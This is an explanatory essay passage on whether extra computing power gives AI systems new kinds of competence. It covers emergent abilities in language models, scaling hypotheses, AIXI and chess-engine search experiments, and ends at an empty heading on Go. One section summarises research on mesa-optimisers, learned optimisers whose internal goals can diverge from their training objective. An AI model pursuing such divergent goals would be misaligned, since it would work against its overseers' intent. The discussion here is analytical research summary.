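The historical case for computing power comes from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective ..." Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, which would make building in human expertise one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, a method that can use the extra computation overtakes the one built on expertise. Nielsen, in notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the two methods Sutton had in mind. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, list Sutton's examples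 as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told Scientific American that techniques that tried to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". His colleague Murray Campbell added that nobody in the 1950s would have guessed that a computer would have to examine 100 million positions a second to come close to the world champion.

However, Sutton's lesson is about which designs win. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, summing it up as "more computation and less built in knowledge". Replacing a program's built-in knowledge with a learning method is a redesign. A researcher can accept all of Sutton's cases and still think that a faster computer would not have given any of the losing programs a new kind of competence.

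### Direct and indirect routes

More resources can lead to a new ability in two ways. On the *direct route*, the same system does something new when it gets more resources. On the *indirect route*, cheaper resources let engineers build a different system that has the ability.

Machine translation is a clear example of the indirect route. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. The IBM team blamed the delay on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. In 2021 prices, a gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. The team's collection of parliamentary records contained 2.87 million sentences. Cheaper storage made a new kind of translation program possible, but it did not give existing translation programs new kinds of competence.

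The same thing happened with neural networks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that the basic learning methods existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with large datasets and the parallel processing of graphics chips. Simpler methods often do better on small datasets. Once there was enough data and computing power, translation engineers replaced their hand-built systems with trained networks, which was a qualitative change for the field.

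| Example | What grew | Did the design change? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's pawn offer | Search depth | No |
| Deep Blue from 1996 to 1997 | Speed | Yes, experts also refined its chess knowledge |
| Translation from 1949 to 1988 | Speed, storage and digital text | Yes, statistical methods became practical |
| Neural networks from the 1980s to the 2010s | Data and parallel processing | Partly, with old learning methods and new networks |
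| Language models of increasing size | Network size, data and training computation | Mainly in size |

Much of the evidence people cite for the view therefore concerns the indirect route. IBM could have tried the direct route in 1996, when Deep Blue played on a parallel computer with 32 nodes and the same building held one with 128. The team didn't use the larger computer because it was expensive and other researchers needed it. In the 1997 rematch, an upgraded Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, but both its hardware and its chess knowledge had been upgraded, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

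### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

Language models are the most prominent evidence for the direct route, if network size counts as a resource. For the BIG-bench project, 450 researchers assembled 204 tasks to test these models. Larger models did steadily better on most tasks, but on some, performance stayed near zero through several sizes and then jumped. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of three-digit addition, which GPT-3 could suddenly do at 13 billion parameters (weights) and another model, LaMDA, at 68 billion.

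In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They cited Anderson's essay for the idea, according to *Emergence* (2025). *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they collected more than 100 abilities. In this account, arithmetic from a few worked examples appears at about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ training operations.

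A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with a paper on whether emergent abilities are a mirage. The addition tests gave a point only for a completely correct answer, so if the sum was 378, an answer of 376 scored the same as −9.34. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a gradual rise. They also made "emergence" appear in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

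Some arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$P = p^{10}$$

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
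| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

The middle column rises by equal amounts, while the last column makes the skill seem to appear suddenly. A small test strengthens that impression. On 100 questions, a model with a 0.5 chance of getting each step right has about a 91 percent chance of answering none correctly, so a tester would probably conclude that it can't do the task.

Chess results can mislead in the same way. Suppose an engine blunders on 3 percent of its moves and any blunder loses the game. It gets through 40 moves without a blunder in about 30 percent of games. If a faster computer cuts the blunder rate to 1 percent, it does so in about 67 percent of games. A spectator might think the engine had become a different class of player, although it has only become somewhat more accurate at each move.

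### Replies to the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, but they didn't deny that large models can do things small ones can't. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei replied that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. This seems correct for many practical purposes. A program that completes a ten-step task once in a thousand attempts is useless, but one that completes it a third of the time may be worth having if someone can check the answers.

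*Emergent abilities and grokking* illustrates this reply with an athlete training to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a small part of that rise. The hurdle is still real, and many reasoning tasks are like it because one wrong step ruins the rest. Nobody may know the steps of a new task until someone has solved it, so a smooth curve for each step is little help in predicting when the whole task will become possible. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, complained to Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

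A more direct reply, made by Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic in 2024, is that some jumps remain after the scoring rule changes. Later work has tended to support him. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Certain abilities appeared once the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under continuous measures. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. By that definition, a small model with long training could have an ability that a larger but less trained model lacks.

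*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. The mirage argument doesn't easily explain these changes, since none of the measures is a pass-or-fail score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some reported jumps but not all, because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) largely agrees and adds that mixing different tasks in one score can also create false jumps. The mirage argument still has adherents, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the underlying improvement as smooth and predictable.

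Even genuine jumps in ability don't prove that quantity becomes quality. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size can differ in whether they acquire an ability, depending on their random starting weights, and that when the ability appears during training is also partly due to chance. The overall loss falls smoothly throughout. One explanation is that a model learns many small skills abruptly, at different times, and the average hides the individual jumps.

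The same study intervened on a handful of *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, and brought out an ability before it would have arisen on its own. Most of the necessary machinery must already have been there. If so, more training made it more likely that a small missing part would form, but no fixed amount of training guaranteed it. This claim is weaker than "enough quantity becomes quality", but it is probably closer to what happens in these networks.

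There are also rival explanations of the new abilities. Lu and colleagues, whose work *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* discusses, attributed them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning* (the use of examples in the prompt). *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) adds that larger models benefit more from training to follow instructions. A smaller model might fail a test because it doesn't understand what the tester wants, and a larger one might pass without being any better at the task itself.

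In some cases the extra resource is again chain of thought rather than size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a sharp improvement in adding large numbers when users prompted models to work step by step. This is a fairly pure form of the direct route. The report also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

### Whether the view can be wrong

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise a different objection, which would apply even if every reported jump were genuine. They split the *scaling hypothesis*, the claim that cognitive ability grows with training computation, into two versions. The weak one is about loss, which falls as a power law of computation:

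$$L = aC^{k}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on data that the model hasn't seen, $C$ is the amount of computation, $a$ is a constant and $k$ is a negative exponent, between −0.07 and −0.35 in early studies. At $k = -0.1$, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 21 percent. This version could turn out to be false, for example if the curve flattened, and abilities can't be predicted from it alone.

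The strong version of this view is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that it isn't falsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model shows nothing new, a supporter can say the next one will. Cognitive scientists who explain human abilities as emergent are in a better position, since they already know which abilities people have and can test explanations of how they arise. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests made for humans measure the same thing in machines, and recommend that researchers announce their predictions and scoring methods before running an experiment.

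Their argument works against the strong version as they state it, but a supporter doesn't have to claim unpredictability. Du and colleagues' definition suggests a testable version, in which an ability should appear in any model whose loss falls below a certain value, whatever the model's size. Such thresholds are still hard to predict for trained networks, and *From Approximation to Emergence* lists forecasting them from smaller experiments as an open problem.

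They are easy for a classical chess engine. In the earlier example, the engine starts making the queen sacrifice once it searches deeply enough to reach the payoff.

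## The view that learning method and breadth of task decide

A chess engine can represent the queen sacrifice because it is a sequence of legal moves. If the engine searches deeply enough, it finds that the sacrifice eventually wins material, which its evaluation function scores highly. People who hold the third view think that, in general, extra computing power gives a system a new kind of competence only if the system can represent that competence and its task rewards it.

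Either condition can fail in chess. A human player may notice that an opponent is tired and steer the game into complications. This would win games, so the task rewards it, but an engine whose only input is the board cannot detect tiredness. A human teacher may also play a weak move on purpose so that a child can find the reply. The engine could output the same move, but its objective doesn't reward teaching, and a faster processor won't change that. If a system learns, its training procedure must also be able to find the competence.

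### Narrow objectives and narrow tasks

A system with a narrow objective can still have a broad task. In the board game Hex, two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A Hex program has one objective, winning, and everything that affects the outcome is on the board. A language model in its basic form also has one objective, predicting the next word, but the words come from texts about almost every subject. After "She left the ice cream in the freezer, and by evening it had", a model predicts better if it has learned something about what freezers do. Other sentences require arithmetic, or keeping track of which character in a story is dead.

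A task can also be hard without being broad. Chess is too hard for any computer to solve completely, yet a program can play it superbly without information about anything else.

A text predictor nearly meets the definition of a narrow system, since its inputs, outputs and measure of success are all fixed. But people can write down almost any problem as text. Nobody can state a medical or legal problem using only chess positions and moves, at least not in a form that a chess network's training would help it solve.

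### Reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Rich Sutton co-wrote, makes the boldest claim for a single objective. It hypothesizes that the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence, can all arise because they help an agent collect more *reward*, a number that the environment returns at each step. If so, researchers would not need a separate objective for each ability.

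For example, suppose an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company to collect as many as possible in the real world. The reward is simple, but it is hard to maximise in such a complex environment. If the pebbles arrived on a conveyor belt and the agent could only push them left or right, the same reward would require little more than sorting.

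Silver and colleagues make a similar distinction about Go. Earlier researchers had treated openings, local tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, and it learned all of these abilities together. Silver and colleagues describe Go as a simple environment and the resulting abilities as specialised. They look to environments as complex as the natural world for general intelligence, and they don't suggest that more training on Go would produce it.

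They also present the route to general intelligence as a conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism seems partly fair. An agent that performs a task perfectly must have the abilities the task demands, but this is close to true by definition. The examples from Go and chess can't show whether a learning agent would get anywhere near perfect performance in richer worlds, which is what matters in practice.

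Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but they object to using a single number. Suppose that a kitchen robot has three plans, which score as follows:

| Plan | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

An owner who wants some of each would choose C. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, C always gets 4, while the better of A and B gets at least 5 whatever the weights. Another formula, such as the lower of the two scores, would favour C. However, some preferences, such as putting any gain in safety ahead of any gain in cleanliness, cannot in general be expressed as a single number.

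Their objection about new tasks is more relevant here. An agent that has only received one reward signal has no basis for changing its behaviour if the reward changes. Vamplew and colleagues propose agents that receive several rewards and learn about all of them, including those that don't currently matter. Such an agent could switch goals almost immediately. A chess network trained only on wins and losses may have played millions of short games without learning how to aim for a short game.

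Silver and colleagues would probably answer that a rich environment provides the necessary variety even with a single reward. An animal that pursues only food still has to cope with injury, drought and new competitors. Coping with these would teach it to handle new circumstances, but perhaps not new goals. Both groups agree that a competence has to come from something in the agent's experience, and neither gives a reason to expect broad abilities from a program that plays one board game for one reward.

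### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern applied similar reasoning to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. In the strong version of the hypothesis, researchers need only a network design that suits many kinds of data and keeps improving as it grows. They can then train larger and larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and each piece then scales. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same labels for a different distinction.)

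Gwern explains the strong version by following a network as it learns to predict text one character at a time. The error is in bits per character, and the numbers are only rough illustrations:

| Error | What the network can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Guess at random |
| 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3–4 | Spell words and use punctuation |
| Below 3 | Group words that often occur together |
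| About 2 | Write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1–2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict as well as a person |

The later improvements capture a lot of meaning even though they save few bits. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a network that ignores gender has to guess between "he" and "she". An even guess between the two adds one bit of error, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Gwern argues that the last few tenths of a bit therefore contain most of what people call understanding, such as causes, motives and logic.

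This explanation depends on the breadth of the data. Gwern writes that "neural nets are lazy", meaning that training finds easy solutions first. A network can memorise thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take. Memorising stops working only when the data contain too many different sums to store. Some agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands of levels began to cope with unseen ones.

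Training on narrow data does not push a network to learn general methods. A network that models only Pluto's orbit can treat the details of that one system as given, so learning a general method for analysing physical systems would be wasted effort. Gwern thinks adding a few thousand other solar systems might make the general method worthwhile, but says nobody can work out the necessary number in advance.

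Gwern's figures also allow a rough comparison between broad and narrow training. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second). AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, took about half as much by OpenAI's estimate. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic from a few examples in the prompt, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Twice the computation is unlikely to explain this difference. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that training with a very large amount of computation can produce a pure specialist.

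Silver and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that text is enough. Learning from a fixed collection of data, they argue, mainly solves problems that somebody in the data has already largely solved. For example, a huge record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. They add that prediction alone doesn't tell an agent which action to choose. Gwern partly answers this second point by noting that text is full of people making plans, so a good predictor can produce plans too. Engineers have had a robot fetch a can of Coke by following steps from a language model. The first point is harder to answer for abilities that no human has. Self-play can go beyond anything in human records, but unlike learning from text, it is limited to the game.

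### Designs that need only computing power

For a few designs, more computing power really would be enough to solve almost any problem. The simplest is *universal search*, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number is one example, since anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

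1. Choose a programming language in which every program is a string of bits and no program is the beginning of another.
2. In phase $i$, run every program $p$ shorter than $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits.
3. Check each output. If one is correct, stop.
4. Otherwise, start the next phase, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Short programs get more time than long ones, and a program that never stops can't hold up the others. If program $p$ would find and check a solution in $T$ steps, Levin search needs at most about

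$$2^{\ell(p)} \times T$$

steps in total. Nobody has to know in advance which program it is. The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ also stays the same as the problem grows, so in the mathematical sense Levin search is as fast as the best program apart from a constant.

The constant is the difficulty. Suppose that the right program needs 1,000 steps and the computer runs a billion steps a second:

| Length of the program | Time for Levin search |
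|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 21 bits | 2 seconds |
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 40 quadrillion years |

Blind search takes twice as long for each extra bit in the program. A 100-bit program is about as long as a twelve-letter word, and useful programs are usually much longer.

Hutter replaced the enormous multiplier with a factor of 5. His algorithm spends 10 percent of its time listing mathematical proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, 10 percent working out those time limits, and 80 percent running the fastest program it has found. But it first has to reach the relevant proof, and the number of possible proofs doubles with each extra bit of length. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the delay exceeds $10^{300}$ steps. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous".

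Levin search doesn't cover agents that must act in an unknown world. For them, Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, which he sets out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003). At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step. The final sum covers every program $q$ that would have produced all the observations and rewards, past and imagined, in response to those actions. Shorter programs count for more.

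Like minimax, AIXI's formula looks ahead through a tree and takes the maximum at its own turns. At the other turns, it takes a weighted average over what the world might do, while a chess engine takes the opponent's best reply. The larger difference is that programmers give a chess engine the rules of chess, whereas AIXI considers every computable set of rules and discards those that conflict with its experience. In principle, the same formula could learn chess, shogi or medicine.

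No computer can calculate AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He also devised a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per move, and which itself takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps per move. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000), he compared a similar agent with brute-force minimax at chess. The agent is superior to any minimax strategy that takes time $t$, provided that it gets $2^l$ times as long, which is a factor of about $10^{30}$ even when $l$ is 100 bits.

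So computing power alone can give general competence, but only to designs that are already general, and only in amounts nobody could supply. These designs are slow because they try programs almost blindly. A search that reuses earlier solutions can need much less computation when the tasks are related. Schmidhuber (2004) designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver to search this way.

Gwern once suspected that next-word prediction was another idea of this type, correct in theory but needing more text than exists or impossibly large networks. He changed his mind because of GPT-3. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, so it doesn't have to try every possible network. It isn't guaranteed to find the best program, but it finds useful ones at a cost companies can afford.

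### A search that selects another searcher

A search with a narrow objective could produce a much more general system if it searches over programs or network weights and selects a program or network that itself searches or learns. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analyse this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. If the training procedure, which they call the *base optimiser*, produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*.

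The definition is about how a system works inside, so it belongs with the test of new mechanism. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; the person who designed it did the searching.

Natural selection is the standard example. It favours organisms that leave more descendants, and most organisms, including plants, follow fixed responses that selection has tuned. But selection also produced human brains, which can compare plans for situations that none of their ancestors met. People can therefore build computers and play chess. They also pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this only an "evocative analogy" and admit that the biology is more complicated.

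They use a simple model to explain why a varied task favours such an outcome. One bit of *optimisation power* is enough to halve a set of candidates. Suppose that the base optimiser has $P$ bits to spend on a system that will face $N$ situations, each of which needs a different strategy. It can tune the system for each situation separately, or it can build in an ability to search, which contributes $x$ bits in every situation and costs $f(x)$ bits to build. The best choice is

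$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

To put numbers on this, let $P$ be 10,000 and suppose that building the search costs $x^2$ bits:

| Number of situations | Tuning for each situation | Search in each situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,999.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 495 bits | 10 bits |
| 200 | 0 bits | 100 bits |

With two situations, almost all the help comes from tuning, but with 200, the entire budget goes into building the searcher. The formula for how much of the budget each one uses is arbitrary, and real situations overlap, but the shift makes sense because tuning has to be divided among the situations, whereas a search ability works in all of them.

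This requires three conditions. First, the base optimiser must search a space that contains systems able to search or learn. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never become an optimiser, but a network with memory is a better candidate. Second, the task must be varied. Noughts and crosses, for instance, has simple rules for perfect play, so a learned search would add nothing. Third, generality must bring an advantage during training. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so a search mechanism that helps only when complete may never develop. A penalty on running time also favours ready-made responses over search.

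A system may not always need variety within its task to learn a general method. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training procedure that is strongly biased towards short programs and uses only one long, complicated maze. A general path-finding program could be shorter than a list of every turn, so the procedure might select a program that solves all mazes. Gwern's example of Pluto is different because a single orbit is simple enough to describe directly. The maze program still gains only the ability to solve mazes, because nothing in its training favours anything wider.

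| Condition | Natural selection | AlphaZero's training | Alpha-beta engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search can select | Organisms with brains | Weights for a fixed network | Chess moves |
| Variety of the task | Changing environments | Many positions in one game | One position at a time |
| Advantage of generality | Survival in new situations | Better play in unfamiliar positions | None |

An alpha-beta engine meets none of the three conditions. It searches over moves, so the best it can find is a good move. It never tries out changes to its evaluation function or its search rule. A version of the engine that could also learn shogi would gain no advantage in a chess game, and the engine has no process that could select such a version.

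AlphaZero comes closer, because its training searches over network weights. Hubinger and colleagues point out that programmers wrote the tree search in the best chess and Go programs by hand. They think a network without this help would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Even then, chess training would favour a search over chess positions and would not reward it for also working elsewhere.

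## More search with a fixed design: chess engines

Extra thinking time doesn't change a chess engine's design, and its effect is easy to measure. An experimenter can have the engine play a copy of itself that searches longer or deeper, and count the results. Plaat gives students the exercise of halving one copy's time and seeing how its rating changes. If more search only strengthens the competence the engine already has, its rating should rise smoothly with the search budget and level off as play approaches perfection. If more search produces a new kind of competence, the engine should start to play a different sort of chess at some budget.

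### Rating points per half-move

Ken Thompson ran the first matches of this kind in 1982 with Belle, then the world champion chess computer. One version always searched one half-move, or *ply*, deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply between depths 3 and 8 gained Belle 246 Elo points on average. A second experiment, over depths 4 to 9, gave 217 points per ply. Other teams found gains of about 200 points per ply for their own programs, and few saw clear signs that the gain shrank as depth increased.

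However, Thompson's matches were only 20 games long. If the deeper version scores 75 percent in 20 games, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20}} \approx 0.097$$

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. In Elo terms, the extra ply could be worth anything from about 40 points to 480. Heinz concluded that none of the early experiments was statistically significant and that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

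Heinz himself used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, and played 17,150 games. In 2,500 of them, two identical copies met at eight plies, to check that the opening book was fair. The rest were matches between versions one ply apart:

| Depths | Deeper version wins | Draws | Deeper version loses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
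| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

The gain from searching one ply deeper fell by half between depths 7 and 12. Heinz found with 95 percent confidence that the gains at depths 9 to 12 were smaller than those at 6 to 8, but he couldn't determine the rate of decline and tested only one program.

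Stockfish 9 shows the same pattern at greater depths. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, doubling its thinking time added 109 points when it had 15 seconds for 40 moves and 45 points when it had 20 minutes. Searching a ninth ply added 254 points, but from depth 20 onward no extra ply added more than 56. The slowest matches had only 100 games, so the individual figures are rough.

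### Draws and changes of mind

Part of the levelling off comes from draws, so it is weaker evidence than it appears for the view that more resources give more of the same. In Heinz's matches, the deeper version lost about as often at depth 12 as at depth 7, but it won less and drew more. When both sides make few serious mistakes, the better player has fewer chances to win.

In the Stockfish project's own tests, the size of a newer program's lead depends on the openings and on how the lead is measured. *Useful data* reports games between Stockfish 17 and the older Stockfish 14 at about a minute per side. Stockfish 17 leads by 72 Elo points from balanced openings and by 164 from openings that give one side an early advantage. With balanced openings, its Elo lead shrinks as games get longer, from 108 points at ten seconds a side to 72 at about a minute. But measured by thinking time, its lead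 grows. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to draw level in the fast games and about 16 times as much in the slower ones.

In *Doubling of time control*, members of a computer-chess forum extrapolated to the point where the engine Komodo would gain nothing against itself from another doubling of its thinking time. They estimated that this would happen at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, with every game drawn. One member expected that Komodo would still not be quite unbeatable at that rating. If so, games against itself would stop showing improvement before the engine reached the limit of its design.

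Researchers can avoid ratings by having an engine search a set of positions to increasing depths and recording when its preferred move changes. Heinz reports that Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn did this with the program Crafty on 347 positions. At each depth from 9 to 14 plies, Crafty chose a different move than it had one ply earlier in 15 to 17 percent of positions, and this rate hardly declined as depth increased. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its move about 15 percent of the time at depth 16.

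So engines keep changing their choice of move at a steady rate even as the rating gains shrink. Presumably more and more of the changes are between moves that are about equally good. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that diminishing returns depend on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the number of pieces. The skill gained from extra search therefore varies, even within chess.

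### An old engine on new hardware

Playing a program against itself also tends to exaggerate its gains. Stockfish 13 led Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches, but by only 379 on a rating list that includes many other engines. Testing against a different program avoids this problem, and the best-known test of this kind is hippke's experiment with Rebel 6.0.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for carrying it out. The experiment was meant to separate three sources of progress: better software, faster computers, and software better suited to fast computers. It involved running a new engine with only as much computing power as an old machine had, and an old engine with as much as a new machine has.

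In hippke's first attempt, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was large. For the full test, hippke rented a server and played 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13. Each engine had one processor and 128 MB of memory, with no opening book, no endgame tables and no thinking on the opponent's time. Rebel won no games and drew 18, all with the white pieces. This put it 941 points behind, with an uncertainty of 63. Stockfish 13 had a rating of about 3,630 at that speed, so hippke placed Rebel at 2,689, against 2,415 on its original Pentium 90. Per doubling of its search budget, the gain was

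$$\frac{2689 - 2415}{\log_2(17{,}500{,}000 / 90{,}000)} \approx \frac{274}{7.6} \approx 36$$

The new hardware accounted for less than a quarter of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on a Pentium and Stockfish on a modern machine. In a smaller trial, hippke found that the two programs were about equally strong when Rebel examined 16 million positions a move and Stockfish 20,000, so 25 years of redesign had about the same effect as an 800-fold increase in search.

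The estimate of 36 points per doubling is uncertain. The 941-point gap depends on 18 draws, and with half as many it would have been about 120 points wider. More seriously, Rebel on the Pentium never played Rebel on the server, and the two ratings come from different lists, compiled decades apart with different opponents. If the lists' scales differ by up to 100 points, the true gain could be anywhere from 23 to 49 points per doubling.

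Other evidence suggests that 36 points per doubling is low. Figures that hippke collected for Houdini 3 show a gain of 557 points in self-play over five doublings, from 128,000 positions per move to about four million. Scaled down by the ratio of Stockfish's two ratings, 379 to 631, that is about 67 points per doubling. Either Rebel makes poor use of computing power its programmer never planned for, or the two rating lists don't match.

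Designs do seem to suit particular budgets. On rebel13.nl, Stockfish 8 played ProDeo, an engine of an older style, with both programs set to the same nominal depth:

| Depth | ProDeo's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 12 | 30% |

Stockfish skips so many moves that it misses a lot in a shallow search, but the time it saves lets it search much deeper under a time limit. Comparing the two engines only at depth four would therefore have led to choosing the weaker one.

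The reverse test gives a similar result. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke cut Stockfish 8's search budget until its rating fell to 2,850, about Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994 could have handled that much search, whereas Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chess chips in 1997. The 1994 date is approximate because engine and human ratings come from different pools of players.

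### Newer measurements with a fixed network

Two studies from 2026 vary the search of an AlphaZero-type program while its network stays the same. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network of 6.32 million weights for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. It then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which had fixed budgets of its own:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain per doubling |
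|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The program's rating therefore varies by almost 1,600 points with the same weights. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way, so the drop from 141 to 57 is clear, but the drop from 57 to 41 is not. At the largest budgets, the program also follows up to 16 lines at once and starts each without the results of the others. This may make the last step look slightly smaller than it should.

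*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a paper posted on a chess forum for comment, reports a gain of about 55 points per doubling of searches, with no levelling off up to 12,800 searches a move. This disagrees with Braun less than it seems to, because Alsakka's program gained about 62 points per doubling between 1,600 and 12,800 searches, close to Braun's 57 over nearly the same range. Alsakka probably measured the middle of a curve that is steeper at lower search counts and flatter at higher ones.

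Alsakka also describes how easily such measurements go wrong. A modified search seemed as strong as the original with a fifth of the computation, based on ratings with an error of 89 points. Thousands of games between the two versions then showed that the new one was about 200 points weaker when both used the same number of searches.

### Why fast search did not carry over to Go

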